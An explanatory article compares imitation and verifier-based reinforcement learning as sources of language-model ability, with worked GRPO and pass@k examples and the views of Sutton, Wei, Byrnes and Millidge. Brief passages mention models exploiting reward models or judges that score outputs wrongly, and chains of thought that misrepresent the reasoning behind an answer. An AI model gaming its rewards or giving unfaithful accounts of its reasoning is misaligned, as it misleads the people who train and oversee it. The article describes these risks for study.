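# Verifiers and imitation as sources of improvement in AI capabilities

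## What imitation and verification mean in training a language model

A language model can improve in two main ways. It can learn to reproduce text written mostly by people, or it can attempt tasks while an automatic check rewards the successful attempts. Researchers disagree about which produces lasting gains in ability.

Most current models are trained by both imitation and verification, sometimes in alternation, and one common technique is a form of both. So the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly what each stage does.

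### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a vast body of text. The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular habit of answering questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the DeepSeek-V3 model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company took the text for the base model from ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Describing pretraining data as human text is therefore only approximately correct.

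Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model does the same prediction exercise on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each a prompt with an answer worth copying. In the conventional recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ.

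Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the output. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), which coined the name, used about 30,000 prompts, consisting of school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The gains were modest. The model with 8 billion parameters improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while the version with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%.

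RLVR was a finishing step there, but it became a central stage of training in OpenAI's o1 and in DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related experimental model that skipped SFT, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that SFT normally makes one or two passes over the data, while RLVR can make hundreds or thousands over a few problems. RLVR runs don't always repeat problems that often, and the R1-Zero run covered its questions only 1.6 times.

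### Verifiers, reward models and judges

A verifier is a procedure that decides, without a person, whether an output is correct for a given task. Lambert gives two small examples. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a box. A program extracts the answer by pattern matching and compares it with 77. In the second, the model writes a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The program runs the function on inputs whose correct outputs are known (the tenth number must be 55) and, in the usual set-up, gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes. The second task has no single right answer, since many different functions would pass. Lambert recalls that his group first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards"; the final name also covers tasks like this one.

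A reward model is a network trained, usually on human preferences, to output a score. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output, perhaps against a list of criteria. Both can score things that no short program can, such as whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear. But both rely on learned weights, and a model trained against their scores for long enough may learn to produce outputs that they wrongly score highly.

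The literature uses these words loosely. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "Verifier-Guided RL" for methods in which a neural network approximates correctness, and reserves RLVR for programmatic checks such as compilers, equation solvers and proof checkers. The survey also claims that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That seems roughly right for proof checkers but is too strong for code, because a compiler establishes only that a program compiles, and tests establish only that it behaves correctly on the inputs tested.

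Verifiers can also reject correct answers. When Lambert and colleagues evaluated models on MATH, a set of competition problems, they found that looking for the final answer in three ways, instead of requiring one format, sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points. The strict check had marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting.

DeepSeek-R1's training used all three instruments: rules, a model acting as a judge, and a reward model. Rules scored answers in mathematics, code and logic. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek-AI kept only the pairs with a clear margin. It then trained a reward model on 66,000 of these pairs, so R1 learned from DeepSeek-V3's judgments indirectly. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs.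 Even for general tasks, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

### The two objectives

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. This is a product of one probability per token, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The objectives are then:

- **Imitation:** maximise the average of log π(y | x), where x and y come from a fixed collection of texts.
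- **RLVR:** maximise the average of v(x, y), where x comes from a set of tasks, the model itself samples y from π(· | x), and v is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0.

Pretraining and SFT share the imitation objective and differ in the text. RLVR implementations often subtract the KL penalty from theirs.

An imitation update raises the probability of the next token in the training text at every position. Because probabilities sum to one, the other tokens lose the same amount in total, though some of them might have led to an equally good answer. This happens whether or not the text is right, and whether or not the model would ever have written it unaided.

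A small change in the model's parameters does not change the verdict on a fixed text, but it does change how often the model writes texts that pass, so RLVR uses the gradient of the average verdict. By a standard identity, this gradient equals the average of v(x, y) times the gradient of log π(y | x). The gradient of log π(y | x) is also the imitation gradient. An RLVR update therefore makes particular texts more likely, as imitation does, but the texts are the model's own attempts and each is weighted by its verdict. The identity holds for attempts sampled from the current model (on-policy sampling), so training has to keep generating new ones.

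### One step of GRPO

The best-known algorithm for doing this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, and DeepSeek-R1 made it popular. Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and the verifier accepts two of the attempts. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

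GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, since two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58 up to rounding. Every token gets the advantage of its attempt, so the update raises the log-probability of tokens in the correct attempts and lowers that of tokens in the wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how much changing any one token's probability can improve the objective in a single update.

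This is a crude way to assign credit. If the model makes a blunder but recovers and succeeds, training reinforces the blunder as much as the step that solved the problem. The method relies on many attempts, over which steps that appear more often in successes than in failures should become more likely overall.

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which counts as no update.) The KL penalty may still pull the model towards its reference copy, but that pull carries no information about the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update is the standard deviation of the rewards times the difference between the average gradient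 of the correct attempts and that of the wrong ones. The standard deviation is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for two successes in eight, 0.33 for one, and zero when all attempts get the same result.

Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight attempts is unanimous with probability p^8 + (1 − p)^8. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with public solve rates for one fixed model, Llama-3.1-8B. With eight attempts per problem, 44% of the problems would yield no signal, and with 64 attempts, 17% would yield none. The proportions would differ in a real training run, because the model changes as it learns. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples others in their place. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become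 +0.75 and −0.25.

A verifier only checks attempts, so RLVR has nothing to strengthen unless the model sometimes produces a correct one. That ability has to come from earlier training. DeepSeek-AI credits the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data with enabling its base model to generate plausible candidates, and reinforcement learning can then find the good ones among them.

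### Rejection sampling, which is both

The same eight attempts can instead be used for rejection sampling, which discards the six wrong ones, adds the two correct ones to a set of examples, and runs ordinary SFT on that set. The update is strictly imitation, since it maximises log π(y | x) on fixed texts, but the model wrote those texts and a verifier chose them.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI used this technique to train R1. After the first large run of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from the model and kept only correct responses. It then added about 200,000 samples of other kinds and fine-tuned on the combined set.

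There is also a mathematical reason to see rejection sampling as a link between imitation and reinforcement learning. Let p again be the probability that the model solves a given problem. Reinforcement learning maximises the average of p over problems, whereas maximum likelihood, the principle behind imitation, would maximise the average of log p. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the gradient of log p is the average gradient over the successful attempts alone. So training a model on its own verified successes is maximum likelihood, provided that the attempts are fresh and the average is taken problem by problem. The model learns to produce any correct answer instead of one particular text. Maximum likelihood gives more weight to harder problems than reinforcement learning does, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p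 divided by p. A problem that the model solves one time in twenty gets a weight of 20, and one that it solves half the time gets a weight of 2.

"Imitation or verification" therefore treats two choices as one: whose outputs the model trains on, and what selects or weights them. Shao and colleagues describe several training methods with a single scheme like this, which extends easily to the other methods.

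| Method | Who wrote the text | What selects or scores it | What happens to bad text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | mostly people | the developers' choice of sources | the model learns it too |
| SFT on human examples | people | the developers' choice of examples | left out, if noticed |
| Distillation | another model | nothing, or a verifier | left out, if a verifier filters |
| Rejection sampling | the model itself | a verifier | left out |
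| RLHF | the current model | a reward model | becomes less likely |
| RLVR with GRPO | the current model | a verifier | becomes less likely |

Shao and colleagues also tried changing one choice at a time, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters and two mathematics benchmarks. They compared two versions of rejection sampling, one with attempts from the starting model and the other with attempts from the current model as it trained. The two performed about equally well early on, but the version with fresh attempts later did clearly better. GRPO did better still, which they attributed to its graded weights and its penalties for wrong answers. That comparison is less clean because GRPO used a trained reward model, while rejection sampling used a simple correctness rule. Still, a finding that "RL beats SFT" could reflect the source of the training text, how it was filtered, or how mistakes were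 treated, and many comparisons change all three at once.

### Measuring success over several attempts

Some of the dispute turns on whether training makes a model solve new problems or makes it solve the same ones more reliably. Accuracy on a single attempt cannot tell these apart, so researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

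pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.25 and k = 8, this gives 1 − 0.75^8 = 0.90. The model in the GRPO example would usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 90% chance of at least one success in a group of eight.

For a benchmark, one computes pass@k for each problem and then averages the results, and the order matters. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and never solves another. Its average pass@1 is 0.25, but its average pass@8 is only about 0.50, because extra attempts don't help with the second problem. A model that solves each problem a quarter of the time has the same average pass@1, but its average pass@8 is about 0.90. Models that tie at k = 1 can therefore differ widely at k = 8, and rankings can even reverse as k grows.

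In practice nobody knows p exactly. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that putting the measured success rate into the formula underestimates pass@k on average. They instead draw more than k attempts and calculate the chance that k of them, picked at random without replacement, would all be failures. With two successes among eight attempts and k = 4, that chance is 15/70, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79, compared with 0.68 from the naive formula. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, extended the measure from code to other tasks with verifiable answers and raised k into the hundreds. They wanted to find out whether RLVR adds anything that the base model could not already do, which is still disputed.

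## The case that verification drives lasting improvement

The argument that verification matters most is older than language models. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, tried to explain why large AI systems kept becoming unmanageable. He proposed a "Verification Principle" that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find and correct its errors, and the system can grow no larger than those people can understand.

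Sutton's main example was chess. Early programmers wrote rules for which moves to make in which positions, but there were too many kinds of position and the rules interacted in unexpected ways. Programs that searched ahead won out. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could check a move by working through the positions it led to, but not the formula that scored those positions, which people had tuned. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, improved its own scoring formula. Sutton's harder cases came from outside games, such as predicting how long it will take to drive to work, where programmers cannot enter the outcome of every action in advance. At the other extreme, hand-built databases such as CYC might state that birds have wings but could not check whether this was true.

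Sutton was writing about knowledge that people entered by hand, so part of his complaint doesn't apply to pretraining, which has produced very large stores of knowledge without anyone correcting them entry by entry. Pretraining also has an automatic check of a sort, since the model's prediction either matches the next token or doesn't. But the next token only shows what somebody wrote, so a model that reproduces a common error scores well, and nothing in the imitation objective reveals the mistake.

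### Experience instead of human data

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Sutton apply this reasoning to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but argue that further progress needs data that improves as the model does. Developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model, and new theorems and technologies are not in any text yet. Silver and Sutton think only the model's own interaction with an environment can supply data that keeps improving, because any fixed method of generating synthetic data would soon fall behind the model.

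Proponents' best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language that software can check. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated about 100 million more using the proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about rewards. If an expert rates a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the system can't learn strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after an action. People can still provide these, for example by reporting that a cake tasted good after eating it, rather than judging the recipe in advance. For a goal like getting fitter, a reward function might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination over time.

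The case is stronger on rewards than on data. Silver and Sutton call the slowdown in learning from human data demonstrable but give no measurements of it. Their grounded signals are also less precise than the verifiers developers use for mathematics. A step count, for example, measures steps accurately but fitness only roughly, which is presumably why they want the user to keep correcting the reward.

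### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a rule for which tasks a model can learn in this way. He observes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable.

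One of his easy cases is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. This problem meets all five conditions, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly guesses and checks, has worked on problems of this kind. A hard case is the question of whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is good for people, which fails most of the conditions.

| Condition | Packing hexagons | Testing the diet |
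|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | yes, the smaller the outer hexagon the better | only partly, since people may value weight, illness and lifespan differently |
| Fast checking: a few seconds per solution | yes, a program tests for overlaps | no, a trial takes years |
| Checking at scale: many solutions at once | yes | hardly, since each diet needs its own group of people |
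| Low noise: the check tracks real quality | yes, apart from rounding | no, people stray from diets and differ in other ways |
| Graded reward: solutions can be ranked | yes, by the length of a side | yes, on a chosen measure such as blood pressure |

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading a stranger's code for errors is slow, but someone who has already written good tests can check any number of solutions quickly, and an answer key does the same for competition mathematics. Developers can therefore change where a task falls in the table. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" of what neural networks can learn to do well, in a passage that O'Reilly quotes.

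Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he acknowledges that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so they can't show that ease of training is proportional to verifiability. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve" and gives no way to recognise them. Graded rewards help when every attempt at a task fails, because they can rank the failures, but few benchmarks provide such rewards.

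### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best evidence that a system can do without human examples comes from Go, although the first AlphaGo started with them. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers gave it 100,000 games by top amateurs to imitate and then had it play against itself. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which had the rules but no human games. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network, and it usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. Each update moves the network's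 probabilities towards those from the search, and its estimates towards the actual results. The stronger network then improves the next search. The network still learns by imitation, but it copies its own play after the search has improved it.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A second, larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, compared with 3,739 for Lee's opponent. (A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.)

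The 100–0 score overstates the effect of dropping human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. In separate tests, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Two other comparisons are more informative:

- Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It was stronger at first and stayed better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.
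- AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and design as AlphaGo Zero, with the addition of human games and hand-crafted features. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11.

Master is closer to today's language models because it combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Its defeat suggests that human knowledge had become unnecessary and perhaps a slight handicap, though the two programs also differed in their features.

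Go suits this method unusually well. A program can simulate every move exactly and score a finished game without error, with almost no computation. Self-play also provides an equally strong opponent at every stage. Most importantly, one side wins even when both play at random, so the program can learn from the first game. A verifier would reject practically every proof attempted by a language model with random weights, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not get from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards, a gap that human data filled.

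### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The name of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, recalls AlphaGo Zero, but the model started from a base already trained on trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-AI left out only supervised fine-tuning. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried, and that written solutions often omit the reflection and checking that a learner needs.

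The prompt was a short template with instructions to write the reasoning first and the answer second, each inside its own pair of tags. Two rule-based rewards, weighted equally, checked the final answer and the use of the tags. The model received no reward for reasoning in any particular way.

DeepSeek-AI tracked its model's accuracy during training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition of 30 problems with whole-number answers. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and that taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both results are well above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers also grew much longer during training, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives. Length and accuracy both jumped after 8,200 training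 steps, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, so some of the gain came from allowing longer answers.

R1-Zero's results were much weaker outside the tasks with verifiers. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, while the finished R1 scored 83.3%. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and R1 scored 53.3%.

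An intermediate result complicates the case for both sides of the dispute. To make the reasoning readable, DeepSeek-AI began R1's training with thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style. An early version trained on them followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7% on IF-Eval, but it scored only 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to the small size of the example set. Imitation had improved instruction following, which the verifier had not rewarded, but weakened the math skills that the verifier had rewarded. More reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score to 74.0%, so verification recovered most of the loss.

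### Two theoretical explanations

These results don't explain why learning from a verifier should beat copying good solutions. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for models that may write long answers. Let H be the number of tokens a model may use on a problem. An attempt scores 0 until it reaches a correct solution and then 1 for every remaining token, so the score rewards both solving the problem and solving it early. One learner gets n correct solutions from an expert, without scores, while the other gets n attempts by the base model, with scores.

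The proof needs two assumptions about the base model:

- **Heterogeneity:** its solutions to the same problem vary widely in how many tokens they need.
- **Anti-concentration:** it has a reasonable chance of producing an attempt that beats its own average by a clear margin. A model that always writes the same solution would fail this condition.

Under the first assumption, expert solutions vary widely too. Some are direct and others wander before they succeed, and a learner without scores cannot tell which kind to prefer. In the worst case, its shortfall relative to the expert is proportional to H/√n. The learner with scores can pick out the better attempts, and under the second assumption its shortfall is at most proportional to H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows as √H while the second stays constant. With H and n both at 10,000, the shortfalls would be about 100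 and 1, ignoring constants.

Those figures are in tokens, out of a maximum score of 10,000. As a share of the maximum, the gap the theorem guarantees shrinks as H and n grow together. Setlur and colleagues argue that the advantage still means solving more problems, because at large budgets even the best expert can improve only by solving new ones. The theorem also limits how far the expert may differ from the base model, so it doesn't cover copying from a much stronger teacher.

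Their term "verifier-free" can also mislead, because a verifier may still choose the training examples. In one experiment, a small model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. They made the expert solutions by rejection sampling, drawing from the base model until an attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning with a trained verifier still did better, and its lead grew with the token budget and the amount of data. The contrast is therefore mainly between training on successes alone and training on scored attempts, including poor ones. They also report a growing gap on mathematics problems, with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

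*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why RLHF, which first trains a reward model on human preferences, usually works better in practice than training the language model directly on the same preferences. This is puzzling because the reward model cannot contain more information about those preferences than the data does, and sampling from the language model adds none. The paper proves that the two methods produce the same model if optimisation is perfect and the reward models and language models can represent the same set of functions.

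Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations with models that write summaries. The one that held up best relies on the generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. If a simple rule can recognise good answers, a learner can find that rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among models that score well under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible models, while direct training has no such restriction. Reinforcement learning should therefore have little advantage where judging an answer is as complicated as writing one. They say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals.

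Setlur and colleagues do not assume that checking is easier to learn than solving, so the two explanations are independent and could both be true. Swamy and colleagues' puzzle also applies less strongly to RLVR, because running a new program against tests produces a fact that was not in any collection of examples, whereas a reward model can only extrapolate from old judgments.

### Environments or a fresh start

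People who accept most of this still disagree about what to build. The laboratories keep the pretrained base and add verifiable environments, each consisting of a task, the software it runs in and a verifier. DeepSeek-AI's researchers write that the base model already has the potential for complex reasoning, and that "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources" unlock it. R1 could not use search engines or calculators, but they expected to fix this in the next version because a suitable environment is not hard to build. They blamed R1's small gains in software engineering on slow evaluation, which fails Wei's second condition, that verification be fast. For writing and other tasks without a dependable check, they used human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

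Sutton thinks this still relies too much on human data. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he expresses disappointment with the past eight years. He thinks AlphaGo and AlphaZero had already shown what learning from experience could do, and the industry then turned to human data. But he sees the arrival of AI agents as a chance to return to learning from experience.

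In July 2026 Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto to pursue it. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes him as saying that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he had argued a month earlier that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs, which is close to his 2001 principle.

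Sutton's disagreement with the laboratories extends beyond the source of their data. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake" and defend the big world hypothesis. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge can only be approximate and needs constant updating. A training environment is also a simulator, and a model whose weights stay fixed after training can't update them when the world differs from that simulator. If Sutton and Javed are right, adding more environments would not remove the need for models to keep updating after training.

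Silver has also chosen to start from scratch. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining or human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia, an investor in the company, says Silver "is proving" the approach but gives no results. Success would show that general reasoning can be learned without human text, as Go was learned without human games. So far, the two examples of mathematical progress that Silver and Sutton themselves chose, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's work, fit the laboratories' approach better because both systems started from human material.

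## The case that imitation of human data supplies most of the ability

In July 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that language models get most of their ability from imitation, by which he means pretraining and SFT, and that excitement over RLVR had led people to lose sight of this. He thinks RLVR contributes far less, though he agrees that companies use it because it works and expects them to use it more.

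### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes suggests measuring each training stage's contribution by counting how many times it doubles the chance of success at a task. In his made-up example, RLVR raises a model's success rate from 0.1% to 90%, which is about 10 doublings. Imitation had already raised it to 0.1% from the rate of a model that outputs random tokens, which took 322 doublings. That implies a starting chance of about 1 in 10^100, roughly the chance of producing one particular 20-token answer by drawing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

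This way of counting heavily favours imitation, because most of the 322 doublings go into writing coherent text, which even a useless language model can do. Someone who needs the task done would care more about the last 10. Byrnes agrees that the step from 0.1% to 90% matters a lot in practice, but his count measures how much each stage contributes to the model's behaviour rather than to its usefulness.

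He argues on theoretical grounds that a model gets much less information from an hour of computing in reinforcement learning than in imitation. He also cites papers in which base models given many attempts came close to RLVR-trained ones, though he warns against trusting these results too much because the models were old. His other two arguments are based on how models reason in writing and what companies buy.

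Byrnes infers that RLVR has changed reasoning models much less than imitation has, because the chain of thought they write before answering is still mostly readable. Imitation produces readable reasoning because the models learn from readable text. RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so Byrnes would expect it to push the reasoning towards whatever strings of tokens work best, readable or not. The reasoning does contain some strange phrases, but if RLVR had transformed the models, their chains of thought might look like random fragments of many languages.

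DeepSeek-AI's experience partly supports him. R1-Zero had no reward for readable reasoning, and its reasoning drifted into a mix of English and Chinese. But it was still writing in human languages after more than 10,000 training steps. The KL penalty is unlikely to explain this, because DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but didn't tie the model to its starting point.

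The finished R1 is weaker evidence, because its reasoning was readable partly because DeepSeek-AI rewarded readability in training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance. For models whose developers don't publish their rewards, outsiders can't tell how much of the readability is left over from imitation.

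Byrnes argues that companies would have little reason to keep buying data for imitation if verifiers were enough. He thinks they are buying, in particular, reasoning written out by experts. He cites an estimate that each large company spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year on data, but the figure also covers environments for reinforcement learning, and he couldn't separate the two. The purchases show that more imitation data is still useful to companies that already have a great deal of it, but not that imitation supplies most of the ability.

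### Replies to Byrnes

Some commenters on the post doubted that legible reasoning reveals much about the computation behind it. One pointed out that a chain of thought can stay intelligible while omitting steps, using words in altered senses or misrepresenting what produced the answer. Mathematicians often describe having insights without words, yet they write them up in ordinary mathematical language. Another commenter suggested that human language may be an efficient medium for reasoning, in which case a model might keep using it even if RLVR had greatly changed its other behavior.

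Byrnes replied that his claim was weaker. He accepted that RLVR may have given models some new ways of thinking, but argued that it can't have totally transformed them while their reasoning stayed legible. He compared a teenager in her first number theory class with the same person many years later, when she understands some of the most advanced mathematics. Her younger self couldn't understand her later notes, even the parts written in words. He sees no change that large between a model before RLVR and the same model after it.

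He also compared RLVR with AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which surpassed centuries of human chess and Go knowledge by playing against itself. Language models instead absorb human knowledge by imitation, and RLVR then adjusts it. He argued that when mathematicians study a proof found by a language model, they can usually follow it using concepts they already have.

Other readers accepted that the change might be small but thought it could still matter a great deal. One said that pretraining teaches a model facts such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, while RLVR may mostly alter general reasoning and goals. These might take very little information to specify, since a complete reinforcement learning program fits in about 500 lines of code. Byrnes agreed with the general point but added that pretraining also shapes goals. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan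 to put on a coat has learned something goal-like from human text.

This objection seems right, and it limits what Byrnes can conclude. Even if imitation supplied nearly all the information in a model, RLVR could still account for most of the difference between a model that can do research mathematics and one that can't.

### Millidge on data progress

Byrnes also relies on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra. Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the name is a bit of a misnomer, because this category includes better data. Millidge argues that data accounts for a large fraction of "algorithmic progress".

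Millidge thinks few recent algorithmic changes have had a massive effect. The main exceptions are RLVR and mid-training, a stage after pretraining in which the model learns from text closer to the tasks that developers care about, and both depend heavily on their datasets. He mainly compares two families of open models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025. He says that their architecture and training set-up are practically identical, but that Qwen3 performs vastly better because its data is more plentiful and much better targeted. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much like the questions in benchmarks. He suspects that Llama 2 contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark measures.

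He also points to AI laboratories' spending on labelled data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from AI laboratories as far as he could tell. Some of the laboratories' money pays doctors and people with PhDs to write questions, answers and reasoning.

This only partly supports Byrnes, because Millidge's "data" includes more than human text to imitate. It also covers synthetic text and reinforcement learning environments, such as close copies of popular websites in which a model can practise. Millidge is also pessimistic about the need to pay experts to cover every skill. It reminds him of the expert systems era, when developers paid experts to turn their thinking into programs, and he takes it as a sign that models lack some core ability to learn. This is close to Sutton's complaint about hand-built knowledge.

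Millidge presented no detailed measurements and described his evidence as "just vibes". He proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same amount of computing power each time, to see where the gains come from. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small experiment of this kind. It paired each of seven model recipes with each of seven text collections, one recipe and one collection for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved scores as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computing power, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

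The largest runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for large models. The researchers note that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think that better model designs have mattered mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't detect. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives some support to this view, since it attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining to innovations that help more as computing power grows. Millidge's claim therefore has decent support for small models and much less for the largest ones. The experiment also covered only pretraining, so it doesn't compare imitation with RLVR.

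### Distillation and small reasoning datasets

Distillation allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can train the same model either by imitation or by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI tested this with a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters. The model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples produced with R1, but 47.0% when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Yue and colleagues found that distillation enabled a model with 7 billion parameters to solve problems that the base model missed even with many attempts, while reinforcement learning did not.

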